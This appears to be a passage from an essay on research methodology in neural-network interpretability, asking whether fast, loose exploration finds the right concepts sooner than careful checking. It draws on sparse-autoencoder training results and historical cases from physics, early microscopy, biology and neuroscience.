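Leaving out a baseline never leads to surprises this way. Experimenters use "control" to mean both holding a condition constant and running a comparison, and Delbrück recommended relaxing only the constancy. Both discoverers relied on comparisons between plates. If the researcher never counts the word "lava", she gets the same 94 per cent whether the word count would have scored 60 or 96, so nothing in her results can surprise her. The same is true if she never runs her analysis on a random network, a comparison that revealed some of the field's surprises about SAEs.

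Overstated claims don't help either, since she makes them after the experiment is over, and they lead other people to think there is nothing left to look for. Loose definitions may be useful for other reasons while she is still deciding what to study, but they tend to make surprises easy to explain away. If "volcano feature" can mean almost anything that goes with volcanoes, she can describe the unit that responds to line breaks as a volcano feature with an odd sensitivity to formatting, and investigate no further.

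Unchecked code is a mixed case. A bug changes something by accident, and occasionally this reveals a fact about the model. Suppose her script zeroes the wrong unit and the volcano predictions get worse anyway. If she checks the code and finds the mistake, she learns that another unit matters too. But the false result looks exactly like the one she expected, so she has no reason to check.

Of the five kinds of sloppiness, only uncontrolled conditions have the benefit Delbrück described, and a researcher can get much of that benefit without being sloppy. She can deliberately vary the template, the source of the passages and the seed, and log each choice, much as Oberdörster's group proposed to do with particles. But she can deliberately vary only what she has thought of, and nobody counting phages had thought of the lamp. She still needs accidents to find surprises of that kind, and the best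 way to prepare for them is to have her software automatically record everything about each run, including the settings she believes do not matter.

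## The argument that fast exploration finds the right concepts sooner

Delbrück's principle covers only lucky accidents. The broader case for tolerating error combines Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative work with Nanda's advice on speed, and it has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which hypotheses to consider.
2. Measures mislead researchers who choose them before they understand the concepts.
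3. Quick experiments yield more information per unit of time than careful ones.
4. The largest real structures are visible without statistics.
5. Researchers catch their errors before the errors do much harm.

If all five claims are true, researchers who explore quickly and accept some error will find the right concepts sooner than researchers who check every step. None of the three would endorse all five. Olah and Jermyn say little about speed, and Nanda wants careful experiments once there is a hypothesis to test.

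The argument depends most on the claims that the largest structures are visible without statistics and that researchers catch their errors in time. If the first were false, a researcher who distrusted her measures could not tell a discovery from an artefact. If the second were false, colleagues would later lose more time than the fast work had saved.

### Not knowing which hypotheses to consider

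Olah and Jermyn imagine a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy without having heard of nuclear physics. Real physicists were in this position, and the best known is William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. He worked from the theory that the Sun got its heat from gravity, as its material fell together and went on contracting. This meant the Sun had a limited stock of energy, which he could compare with the amount it gives off each year. In an 1862 essay, which he reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (1889), he put the stock at ten million years' supply, or possibly 50 or 100 million if the Sun is much denser at its centre. He concluded that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion.

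Better measurements of the Sun's brightness would not have corrected Thomson, because his mistake was in the list of energy sources he considered. An interpretability researcher may likewise measure very precisely whether a unit responds to volcanoes or to natural disasters in general, and still be asking a question she would drop if she had a better theory. Olah and Jermyn add that a single number may be enough to distinguish two known hypotheses, but it carries too little information to guide a search through a vast space of possibilities.

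Some experimental evidence suggests that testing fixed hypotheses makes people miss other things. In an experiment described in *A hypothesis is a liability*, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher asked students to analyse made-up data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. One group had to consider three specific hypotheses, for example that men and women differ in their average number of steps. The other group had no hypotheses and only had to say what they concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a gorilla. *The data-hypothesis conversation* reports that the students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to notice it.

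Yanai and Lercher's critics reply in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that it is hard to see how spotting an irrelevant gorilla resembles a scientific insight. That seems right, and real data contain nothing so obvious. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a list of hypotheses draws attention away from whatever is not on it, which matters more when the list is less complete. Yanai and Lercher also concede that free exploration produces many false ideas and dead ends.

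When researchers don't know which hypotheses to consider, they can also easily settle on the first one that fits. A physicist comparing two theories of gravity knows which rival he has to rule out. The volcano researcher has no rival in mind, so when her top twenty passages all concern volcanoes, she accepts "it responds to volcanoes" without testing an alternative.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose she starts out giving a 20 per cent chance to "volcanoes", 20 per cent to "natural disasters" and 60 per cent to something she hasn't thought of. She would expect twenty volcano passages nine times in ten if the unit is about volcanoes, and one time in ten if it is about disasters. For the unlisted explanations she can only guess, and she guesses three times in ten. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in volcanoes should now be

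$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.47$$

If she forgets about the unlisted explanations, the last term disappears and she gets 0.9 from the same evidence. Nanda gives similar advice without the arithmetic, saying that during exploration a researcher should normally put most of her probability on "something I haven't thought of yet".

People could follow this advice even in the nineteenth century, and Thomson half followed it. He forecast that the Sun could not keep the Earth habitable for many millions of years more unless there were sources of heat "now unknown to us", but he attached no such condition to his estimate of the Sun's past. In 1899 Thomson, by then Lord Kelvin, was arguing that the Sun would not have been ready for life on Earth 50 million years ago. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin objected that year that Kelvin was assuming the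 contraction theory to be complete. Chamberlin asked whether anyone knew enough about matter inside the Sun to rule out unrecognised sources of heat, and suggested that atoms might be "the seats of enormous energies". He also pointed out that scientists had been satisfied with two earlier theories of the Sun's heat, one chemical and one based on falling meteors, and had given up both.

Chamberlin could not have named fusion, but he could see that the list was probably incomplete, because earlier theories had failed and physicists knew little about atoms. They had discovered radioactivity only three years before, and it later cast doubt on the best calculations of the Earth's age as well, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Kelvin Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth*.

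Olah and Jermyn's example supports their premise, but although the physicist would have missed nuclear energy, he did not have to be almost certain of his answer. Interpretability researchers have also had theories fail, first that neurons were the basic units and then that SAE latents were. These failures are equally good reasons to look widely and to doubt the first explanation that fits, but they don't by themselves settle how fast anyone should work.

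### Measures chosen too early

Olah and Jermyn use Anscombe's quartet to show what summary statistics can hide. The quartet is a set of four datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven points, with an average $x$ of 9, an average $y$ of about 7.5 and a correlation of about 0.82, but their plots look very different. One is an ordinary noisy line, another is a smooth curve, and a third is a perfect straight line with one stray point. In the last, ten points share the same value of $x$, and a single distant point produces the whole correlation.

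Olah and Jermyn think that interpretability researchers, unlike researchers in an established field, do not know what their usual statistics leave out. They describe some papers in which researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to a property they care about, and then measure it very rigorously, with many line plots and error bars. That rigour does not help show whether the metric tracks the property at all, which is the weak point. Olah and Jermyn call this pattern a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science".

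Researchers may rely on summary statistics for two reasons. Standard line plots usually need a single number for each point, while showing richer data requires building custom interactive displays. Summary statistics are also easy to defend, because even in the worst case the scientific community sees a researcher who presents her data in a common format as doing science.

#### The tanh study

Their example from their own work concerns the way researchers train SAEs. In its simplest form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

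$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and $f_i$ is how active latent $i$ is, which is never negative. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with the latents' total activity, so most of them stay at zero.

The L1 penalty shrinks latent activations. Suppose only one latent is active and its true strength is $a$. Training then chooses the $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 2, the SAE gives 9. Second-wave researchers ran into this shrinkage, and the Anthropic team believed it partly explained why their SAEs preserved less of the model's performance than they had hoped.

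Jermyn and three colleagues tried replacing the L1 penalty with

$$\frac{A}{B} \tanh(B f)$$

The function tanh rises from zero in almost a straight line and then levels off at 1. For a barely active latent, the penalty is about $Af$, the same as an L1 penalty, and it pushes doubtful latents to zero just as hard. For a strongly active latent, the penalty stays at about $A/B$ however strong the latent becomes, so the penalty no longer makes the SAE understate it. In the example above, with $A = 2$ and $B = 1$, the SAE would give almost exactly 10.

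Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes, reported the results and scored the SAEs with two common statistics. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, and lower is better. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The new SAEs had a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin.

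But when the team looked at the latents, they found them much harder to interpret. They eventually traced this to the tanh SAEs having many more latents that were active very often, the most frequent more than 10 per cent of the time. A latent that is active that often is unlikely to be about a single subject. The team varied $A$ and $B$ over a wide range and tried small changes to the SAE's design, but could not fix the problem, and they put the method aside.

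L0 could not have revealed this because it is the average number of latents active per token. An SAE that picks fifty specialised latents out of many thousands for each token has an L0 of 50. So does an SAE with the same fifty latents active on every token, which would be useless for interpretation. As with Anscombe's datasets, you have to look at the individual data points, here the activations on each token, to see the difference.

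The story is good evidence for Olah and Jermyn's premise, though it also shows that a summary statistic can be useful. The team found the cause of the trouble by counting how often each latent was active, and they knew to look at that count because they had read the latents first. Olah and Jermyn expect metrics in young fields to grow out of qualitative work in this way, and researchers to treat them sceptically at first.

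#### A second look at tanh

Later in 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the question when it tested two newer kinds of SAE that also reduce shrinkage. One of them, TopK, keeps the $K$ most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Both kinds had more frequently active latents than standard SAEs, as the tanh SAEs did.

This time the team inspected the latents more rigorously. They wrote a five-point scale for how consistently a latent followed one pattern, from "no discernible pattern" to a clear pattern with no exceptions, and another for how complex the pattern was. Then they scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each had come from. They left out the passages where a latent was only weakly active, because those looked different enough to reveal the type of SAE. They found no discernible difference between the types.

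They also looked at the most frequently active latents. When an SAE used 100 latents per token, dozens of latents were each active on more than 10% of tokens, and these seemed largely uninterpretable. With 20 latents per token, the frequently active ones did not look like a problem. The team concluded that the tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for SAEs with many latents and few active at once.

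By January 2025 a tanh penalty was part of the team's recipe for training SAEs, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The recipe does not show that tanh had been a good idea all along, because it also used a different activation function and an extra penalty to keep latents from going permanently silent, and the team said they had not extensively tested each choice separately. But the first verdict against tanh evidently did not hold for every kind of SAE. Although reading the latents caught a real failure that the statistics had missed, the team needed blind scoring and a comparison across several SAEs to tell how far that failure would generalise.

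#### Validating a metric

Researchers who cannot trust their metrics have good reason to find out which ones deserve trust. The physicist Richard Feynman makes this point in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), the talk that the phrase comes from. He describes islanders in the South Seas who had seen planes bring goods during the war. To bring the planes back, they laid out runways, lit fires along them, and put a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones, but no planes landed. Feynman compares this to research in which he thinks people don't take care to avoid fooling themselves.

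One of his examples is a 1937 experiment in which the psychologist Young tried to teach rats to always go to the third door from wherever they started. The rats kept going back to the door where they had last found food. Young painted the doors to look exactly alike, used chemicals to change the smell after every run, and covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the room. They still found the old door. He finally discovered that they could tell where they were by the sound of the floor, and when he set the corridor in sand, they no longer could.

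Feynman complains that later experimenters ignored Young's work because he had not discovered anything about rats, even though he had found out what a rat experiment has to control before its results mean anything. An interpretability researcher who publishes an impressive score without asking what produced it makes the same mistake, and so does one who distrusts scores and publishes twenty striking passages with no controls.

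A researcher can test a metric on cases where she already knows the answer. In its notes reconsidering tanh, Anthropic's team admitted that the quantities they optimised were "only proxies for interpretability", and welcomed two attempts to do better. One is RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues. A language model represents both that Paris is in Europe and that people there speak French, and a good method should separate the two facts. To test this, the researcher replaces the part of the model's representation of Paris that the method identifies as the continent with the matching part for Tokyo. If the method is right, the model will now place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language.

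The other attempt, by Makelov and colleagues, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They listed the attributes they considered relevant, such as who is giving and who is receiving, and trained supervised dictionaries of features to represent exactly those attributes. These dictionaries did well on the researchers' tests, while SAEs, trained without this guidance, did worse. Because the supervised dictionaries did well, the tests are less likely to be the reason the SAEs did worse.

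Both approaches have limits. Anthropic's team noted that some facts may not be separable even in principle, since French is a Romance language and its origins tie it to Europe. Makelov and colleagues had to decide in advance which attributes mattered, and a model might use others. So researchers can validate a metric for questions with known answers, but doing so is much harder when the question is what the model's real features are. Olah and Jermyn's distrust is most justified in the harder case, but it does not excuse researchers from checking the scores they can.

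### Information per unit of time

Nanda advises researchers who are exploring to prefer the experiments that teach them the most per unit of time, which are usually quick ones. He calls the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result a feedback loop. A researcher who starts out confused has to go through this loop many times, and she can't do so in parallel because each result affects what she tries next. A shorter loop speeds up the whole project. He regards short loops as one of interpretability's big advantages over the rest of machine learning, where an experiment often means training a model.

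He therefore advises a researcher to write and debug her code on the smallest model she can, and to train on a little data first to see whether the method shows any sign of working. When experiments run quickly, she should make a new plot every few minutes. Before she starts anything that takes more than half an hour, she should ask whether there is a faster way to learn the same thing. If she has learned nothing in two hours, she should try another approach.

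He also tells researchers to fail fast. The largest waste of time he sees is researchers spending weeks or months on a direction that was never going to work, so he would have them ask how to find out as quickly as possible if a direction is doomed. Suppose the volcano researcher plans to spend three weeks tracing the circuit around her unit, assuming that the unit affects the model's predictions. She can test that assumption in ten minutes by zeroing the unit on a few passages. If the predictions don't change, she may have saved three weeks.

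She may also have abandoned a real circuit, since later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part. Information gained per day counts only if it is reliable, and we can work out roughly how much reliability matters. Suppose she has a hypothesis that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, and a test that gives the right answer with probability $p$ either way. Information theory measures what she learns in bits, where one bit would settle the question completely:

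$$I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

A careful test that is right 95 per cent of the time yields about 0.71 bits, or 0.09 bits an hour if it takes an eight-hour day. A quick test that is right 70 per cent of the time yields only 0.12 bits, but if it takes an hour, a researcher can test eight hypotheses in a day and learn more in total. This is the case Nanda has in mind. If the quick test is right only 60 per cent of the time, though, it yields 0.03 bits, and she learns about three times as much per hour from the careful test. At 50 per cent, the quick test yields no information, however fast it is.

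The calculation also assumes she knows how reliable her test is. If the test is right 60 per cent of the time but she treats it as right 95 per cent of the time, she will end the day with eight confident beliefs, about three of which are wrong.

She also can't always make up for a weak test by repeating it. Eight quick tests of one hypothesis are more informative than one if their flaws differ. But if all eight use the volcano passages she took from an encyclopaedia, they will all be wrong in the same way, and she will learn nothing more from the last seven. Nanda's version of the premise allows for this. He says that a researcher who is getting plenty of *diverse* information per unit of time will notice any issues, and her eight tests lack that diversity.

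### Nanda's conditions

Nanda divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing specific hypotheses, and writing up the result to persuade a sceptical reader. He tolerates false beliefs only while a researcher is exploring and still trying to disprove them. At that stage he worries about too much scepticism as well as too little, because a researcher who refuses to follow up a promising but unproven idea will struggle to design a good experiment to test it.

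The standard rises once a researcher has a hypothesis. Before testing it, she should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, then design experiments to check them. She should try dull explanations before interesting ones. She should also trust a result less if it excites her, because most true results are not exciting and a fair number of false ones are. She needs still stronger evidence when she writes up the work, since her readers have not seen everything that convinced her. If an AI system wrote the code for a key experiment, Nanda recommends that she rewrite it by hand to check for careless bugs.

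His main reservation about speed is that haste causes bugs, and he calls the balance a hard one. He prefers ways of going faster that avoid this trade-off, such as choosing better experiments or writing a function for a tedious, recurring task. A bug can occasionally help. In early 2024, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported one in the team's code for reviving latents that had stopped responding to anything. The code wrongly treated every latent as dead at the start of training. The team had to remove the bug and compare the results to learn that it had been improving the training loss.

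Failing fast is also much easier for one project than for a whole research programme. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda recalled that when he entered the field four or five years earlier, he thought researchers might come to understand everything important that happens in a model. He now thinks this ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well", although he still believes it was worth trying. A ten-minute experiment could not have refuted that hope. Researchers kept finding parts of models they could understand, but they could have had these successes whether nearly everything was understandable or only the tidier parts were.

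Nanda has supervised more than twenty papers, and one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for its results that nobody tested. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless. This is an expert's impression, not a count, but it bears on his own advice, because those papers came from researchers who had already been through the stage at which he wants them to try hardest to prove themselves wrong. He does not think they were knowingly careless, since too little scepticism "just feels like doing research", and he says that telling people to try harder to be sceptical is fairly ineffective. A researcher who moves fast can hold some false beliefs for a week without much harm if she really does keep trying to falsify them, but by Nanda's estimate many researchers believe they are doing this when they are not.

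## What early biology shows about tolerating error

Olah and Jermyn defend qualitative work by arguing that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. One of their examples is the cell. Somebody had to see cells through a microscope before cancer researchers could count white blood cells many decades later. They call Robert Hooke's discovery of cells rigorous although it had no error bars, and they think it would stand even if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and never mentioned them.

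The history of early biology supports tolerating early errors only if early biologists worked loosely and their errors did little harm. Hooke's contemporaries and successors made several famous claims with microscopes, some right and some badly wrong, and fairly good records survive of how they checked them.

### Hooke's cork

Hooke was Curator of Experiments at the Royal Society when he published *Micrographia*, his book of microscopic observations, in 1665. In it he describes shaving a piece of cork smooth with a very sharp penknife and thinking he could see pores, though he wasn't sure. So he cut an extremely thin slice, laid it on a black plate because cork is pale, and lit it through a lens. Now he plainly saw something like a honeycomb of little boxes, which he called cells.

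Hooke counted the cells in cork straight away. There were usually about 60 in an eighteenth of an inch, or 1,080 to the inch, from which he calculated 1,259,712,000 in a cubic inch. He cut the cork in two directions to find the shape of the cells, and warned readers that his picture made their walls too thick. He then found much the same texture in the pith of other plants, including elder, fennel, carrots and ferns, except that the pores ran lengthwise. The pith of a feather looked the same from every direction, so he guessed that it was a kind of hardened froth. He could not blow air through any of these materials, but he refused to conclude that the cells had no passages between them, since he had seen cells in green plants full of juice.

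Hooke's discovery was qualitative because it rested on what the cork looked like, but he repeated the observation on other material and reported where the pattern differed. He therefore didn't need the allowance that Olah and Jermyn make for cherry-picking.

His explanations were less reliable. He thought cork was a kind of fungus growing on the tree, when it is dead tissue of the tree itself. He did not know that cells were units of life, and saw them as compartments full of air, which explained why cork floats and springs back when squeezed. The Royal Society was already wary of his theories. According to an 1893 note on the Pepys Diary website, several fellows examined the book before publication, a delay that disgusted Hooke, and the council told him to make clear that he alone was responsible for its theories.

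Hooke's mistake about fungus did little harm, because anyone could see the cells without sharing his mistake. Better checks would not have taken him much further. According to the British Society for Haematology's *Much like a honey comb*, the study of cells made no more progress until the technology improved.

### Leeuwenhoek's little animals

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a tradesman in Delft, made his own single-lens microscopes and wrote to the Royal Society about what he saw. In September 1674 he reported tiny animals swimming in lake water. Until then Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, had published almost all of Leeuwenhoek's letters within months. He published only three of the next twelve, none of them about the animals, according to *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015).

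In October 1676 Leeuwenhoek sent a long letter written as a diary. Lane points out that much of its homely detail concerns possible contamination, though the letter can seem naive. Leeuwenhoek caught rainwater in a new porcelain dish and found no animals in it. He cleaned his vessels, replaced evaporated water with melted snow (the purest water he could get), and noted the dates and the weather. He often looked every day for a week and saw nothing before the animals appeared in great numbers. He also counted them, and reported more than a million in one drop of water in which he had steeped pepper. He later admitted that he could truthfully have said eight million but had feared that nobody would believe him.

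In February 1677 the Society's members twice asked Leeuwenhoek for his method so that they could confirm his observations themselves. Lane says that he kept his microscopical methods secret all his life. In March the Society asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to look for the animals, and he failed to find them. Leeuwenhoek sent declarations signed by eight people, including clergymen, a notary and a medical student who put the number of animals at 20,000 in an amount of pepper-water no bigger than a millet grain. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1677* describes the declarations as largely beside the point, because the members wanted somebody else to reproduce the result from scratch.

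That job went to Hooke, and Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke's Three Tries* reproduces the minutes of the meetings. On 1 November 1677 he put pump water in very thin glass pipes, which he expected to act as extra magnifiers, and found nothing. On 8 November he brought a better microscope and water in which pepper had steeped for two or three days, and still found nothing. By 15 November the pepper had steeped for nine or ten days, and the water was full of animals. Nine named witnesses saw them, including Christopher Wren and Grew, and the minutes record that there was "no longer any doubt" of the discovery. The Society then ordered trials with plain rainwater, with water in which wheat or barley had steeped, and with blood.

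The founders of microbiology checked a striking observation before they accepted it, without using statistics. This counts against the idea that early naturalists simply recorded what they saw. Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch astronomer, suspected that the animals Leeuwenhoek reported were illusions of his sight, and complained that he resolved everything into little globules. Huygens had some reason for doubt, since in May 1677 Leeuwenhoek had reported that muscle filaments consist of tiny globules, which is not how anatomists now describe muscle. The Society could not tell from Leeuwenhoek's letters which of his claims were sound. Huygens accepted that the animals were real after he visited Leeuwenhoek and saw them himself.

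The same episode shows that a check can mislead. Grew's attempt and Hooke's first two all failed to replicate a true discovery. In his own account, Hooke considered several reasons for this, such as a weaker microscope, the wrong season or a difference between England and Holland. He thought it most likely that the animals had not yet appeared in the water, and he waited. If the Society had stopped on 8 November, it would have rejected the discovery after three failed replications. An interpretability researcher who cannot reproduce a colleague's volcano latent should likewise ask whether she has reproduced the conditions before she calls it a false positive.

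Although Leeuwenhoek's discoveries were confirmed in 1677, later scientists could not match the clarity of his lenses. Lane says that they doubted or even dismissed his discoveries over the following centuries, until work in the twentieth century confirmed that he had seen bacteria. Leeuwenhoek's secrecy contributed to these doubts. Hooke may have contributed too, because although he published his methods, he complained that single-lens microscopes strained his eyes.

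### Right about cells, wrong about their origin

The botanist Matthias Schleiden and the physiologist Theodor Schwann proposed in 1838 and 1839 that plants and animals are built from cells. The idea was quite radical at the time, according to *Visionary heretic* (2016), and it raised the new question of whether a body is one individual or many.

Schleiden and Schwann also gave a wrong explanation of where new cells come from. Schleiden thought that a nucleus formed first, out of small granules, and that a new cell then grew around it. Schwann extended the idea to animals, where he thought new cells could form outside existing ones, in a structureless fluid, much as crystals form in a solution. Robert Remak, an embryologist in Berlin, saw red blood cells from chick embryos at various stages of dividing in two, and then confirmed that frogs' eggs begin to divide immediately after fertilisation.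 By the early 1850s he was arguing that all animal cells arise from earlier cells. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow made the principle famous in 1855, and the historian Paul Weindling accuses him of plagiarising it from Remak.

The wrong account lasted some fifteen years. Schleiden and Schwann went wrong because their specimens mostly showed single moments. They saw loose nuclei, small cells and large cells, and had to guess the order in which one became another. Remak corrected them without any new measure. He looked more carefully and chose a better object, the frog's egg, where he knew that the process started with one cell.

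Of the four episodes, this one best supports tolerating early error. The concept of the cell survived after biologists rejected Schwann's account of how cells form, and Remak needed that concept to ask where cells come from. If Schwann had waited to publish until he could explain cell formation correctly, biologists might have gone years without a theory that was already useful.

The concept of the cell survived because the evidence for it did not depend on a theory of how cells form. Anyone could see that a slice of tissue consisted of cells, however they had got there. Interpretability researchers are less well placed, because they often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, and the training assumes that only a few features are active at once. If that assumption is wrong, they will lose some of their evidence that the features exist, as well as their explanation of how the network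 arranges them. Probes and interventions on the model provide evidence that depends less on the assumption, so a researcher who has also used them is more likely to be able to keep her concept when the theory changes.

### Huxley's slime

In 1857 HMS *Cyclops* surveyed the Atlantic floor for the telegraph cable, and the zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley received samples of the mud. He found tiny round bodies in it, which he called coccoliths, and wrongly concluded that they could not be organic because weak acid dissolved them. The error lasted about three years. Huxley gave some of the mud to Henry Sorby, who had already turned similar bodies over in water and found them curved like watch-glasses. Sorby inferred that they came from small hollow spheres, and found such spheres in the mud. Biologists now know that coccoliths are plates made by microscopic algae.

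Huxley tells this story himself at the start of *On Some Organisms Living at Great Depths in the North Atlantic Ocean* (Huxley, 1868), the paper in which he made a much worse mistake. In 1868 he examined the old samples, which had stood in spirits for more than ten years, at a magnification of 1,200. He describes lumps of transparent jelly containing heaps of granules and many coccoliths. He measured some of the granules at a ten-thousandth of an inch across. Iodine stained the granules yellow but left the jelly clear, and caustic soda made the jelly swell. He found no nucleus and no membrane.

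He then wrote that it was important to keep fact apart from interpretation, and gave his interpretation separately. He thought the jelly was living matter, a new member of the simplest class of organisms, and named it *Bathybius haeckelii* after the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel, who had described that class the same year. He also concluded that the coccoliths were parts of its body, like the spicules of a sponge, and wondered whether a common shelled creature of the sea floor might be its offspring. His mistake about the jelly led him to assign real objects to an organism that did not exist.

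Huxley's work is hard to call careless. He used several chemical tests and a better lens than before, and the ship's captain had reported that the fresh mud was remarkably sticky, which seemed to be independent support. But Huxley reported no test of what spirits alone do to sea water.

Two years later Haeckel seemed to confirm the discovery from mud collected in 1869, and drew *Bathybius* as something like an amoeba. His mud had probably been kept in spirits too, since the obituary *John Young Buchanan* records that the jelly occurred on all preserved deep-sea deposits. If so, it was not an independent test. Dolan (2020), in *The famous and lesser-known illustrations of Thomas Huxley's Bathybius*, traces the pictures from one book to the next. Huxley had published three small, crude drawings unlike any known living thing. Haeckel's were more lifelike, and an artist then redrew one for a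 popular 1873 book about the deep sea, on a black background that gave it depth. Dolan thinks this last picture contributed greatly to the creature's fame.

The scientists who caught the error had set out to find the animal. HMS *Challenger* left England in December 1872 to study the oceans, and for three years its scientists found no *Bathybius* in fresh mud. The science writer Richard Corfield describes how two of them worked out why. John Young Buchanan, the chemist, evaporated water from the sea bottom and found almost no organic residue. John Murray, a naturalist, treated mud with alcohol, as the discoverers had, and obtained something that matched their description except that it did not move. There was enough of it that Buchanan's tests should have detected it if it were organic. Buchanan analysed it and found calcium sulphate, which the alcohol had precipitated from sea water in the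 mud. When he dissolved it and let the water evaporate, gypsum crystals formed.

The expedition's leader, Wyville Thomson, wrote to Huxley with doubts about *Bathybius* in June 1875, and Huxley published them that August in *Notes from the "Challenger"* (Huxley, 1875). The paper quotes Thomson's remark that the precipitate took up the biological stain carmine and behaved "in every way" like an organic thing. Thomson still regarded the question as open. Huxley, who had believed in *Bathybius* for seven years, gave the doubts even more weight than Thomson did and said that he was mainly responsible for the mistake, "if it be one". Haeckel kept a picture of *Bathybius* in his popular book until at least the 1879 edition, but no part of the concept survived.

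The correction came from a long voyage, but anyone with a bottle of sea water and some alcohol could have done the decisive test in 1868. The test corresponds closely to a randomised-network control. Huxley's stains could not replace this test, because the precipitate took up stain much as organic matter does.

*Bathybius* is less damaging to Olah and Jermyn's argument than it looks, since they trust a striking pattern only when the measurement could not have produced it, and Huxley himself called the jelly structureless. But most people never saw the jelly, only the 1873 picture, in which an artist had made it look far more like an organism than it did under Huxley's microscope. Readers of an interpretability paper may be in a similar position if they see only a polished diagram of a circuit. The 1976 article *"Bathybius Haeckelii" and the psychology of scientific discovery* attributes the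 discovery to theory instead of observed data. That is a fair account of how Huxley interpreted the jelly, but the jelly was really there, and a less theoretical observer who skipped the control would still have described something that the alcohol had made.

### The cases nobody remembers

People remember Hooke and Leeuwenhoek because they were right. Their stories, like those of lucky laboratory accidents, leave out those who worked the same way and failed. Suppose 1,000 naturalists worked loosely, 100 worked carefully, and each group made ten great discoveries. Half of the discoveries in the textbooks would come from loose work, even though a careful naturalist was ten times as likely to make one.

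The problem affects failures too. Dolan suspects that *Bathybius* would have faded away, as Haeckel's other primitive organisms did, if Huxley's drawings had been the only ones. We know of this error because it had a famous author, good pictures and an embarrassing end. Errors that nobody followed up did not make good stories, and some may have wasted just as much work. Sceptics who cite *Bathybius* are therefore also choosing from a small and unusual set of cases.

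Retelling has also changed the story, making the mistake look more natural than it was. Corfield writes that Huxley stained the jelly with carmine and that it seemed to move, but Huxley's 1868 paper reports neither. The carmine appears in Thomson's letter of 1875.

Even if we take these four cases at face value, nobody in them gained by skipping a check. Schwann gained by proposing a theory before he had good evidence for all of it, which is a different kind of risk. His bold general claim was useful because other people could test it, as Remak did.

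A historian could get better evidence by checking every new organism that one journal described in a single year, such as 1868, to find out how many are still accepted, how long each mistake lasted and who noticed it. She would also need to know how carefully each author had worked, which is hard to judge from published papers. Huxley's paper lists his tests with iodine, acid and soda, but a reader cannot tell from it whether he ever tried the spirits alone.

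## What early neuroscience shows about tolerating error

Interpretability researchers look to neuroscience because the two fields use similar methods. A neuroscientist records from one cell at a time and tries stimuli until she finds what excites it. She also destroys or cools a piece of brain to see what the animal can no longer do. The volcano researcher used similar methods when she read the passages that most activated her unit and then set the unit to zero. Lee Sharkey thinks interpretability inherited its whole paradigm from neuroscience.

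People who defend early looseness can cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize in 1981 for work that began with an accident and needed hardly any statistics. Sceptics can point to brain imaging, where researchers reported false findings for years despite using statistics heavily.

### The edge of a glass slide

In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They worked in the laboratory of Stephen Kuffler, who had found that the cells carrying signals out of the retina respond best to small round spots, light or dark depending on the cell. Hubel and Wiesel planned to map cortical cells with the same spots, but for about a month they made almost no progress.

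Hubel and Wiesel once recorded from a single cell for nine hours. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that they achieved nothing for the first three or four hours. Then, as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their apparatus, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the cat's retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of angles. Wiesel told Nautilus, for *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, that they solved the puzzle when they thought of changing the orientation of the edge.

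The discovery fits Delbrück's principle, since a steady recording made the odd result stand out and the two men then varied one thing to find its cause. It also fits Olah and Jermyn's argument that researchers may not know which hypotheses to consider. Other laboratories had flashed diffuse light at the eyes of cats and found that about half the cells they recorded in this part of the cortex did not respond. They could have measured the response to diffuse light more precisely without learning that cortical cells respond to lines.

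Hubel later described his work with Wiesel as a "massive fishing trip", seldom driven by specific hypotheses. Scientific American's *Remembering David Hubel* (2013) quotes the phrase from his last book and interprets it as a criticism of funding agencies that require a hypothesis in every grant proposal.

### Forty-five cells and no significance test

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded several hundred cells in 24 cats but based their findings on 45 of the cells, studying each for two to nine hours. They ran no significance tests but printed traces of the cells firing, so readers could see, for example, that one cell responded strongly to a vertical slit of light and not at all to the same slit turned horizontal.

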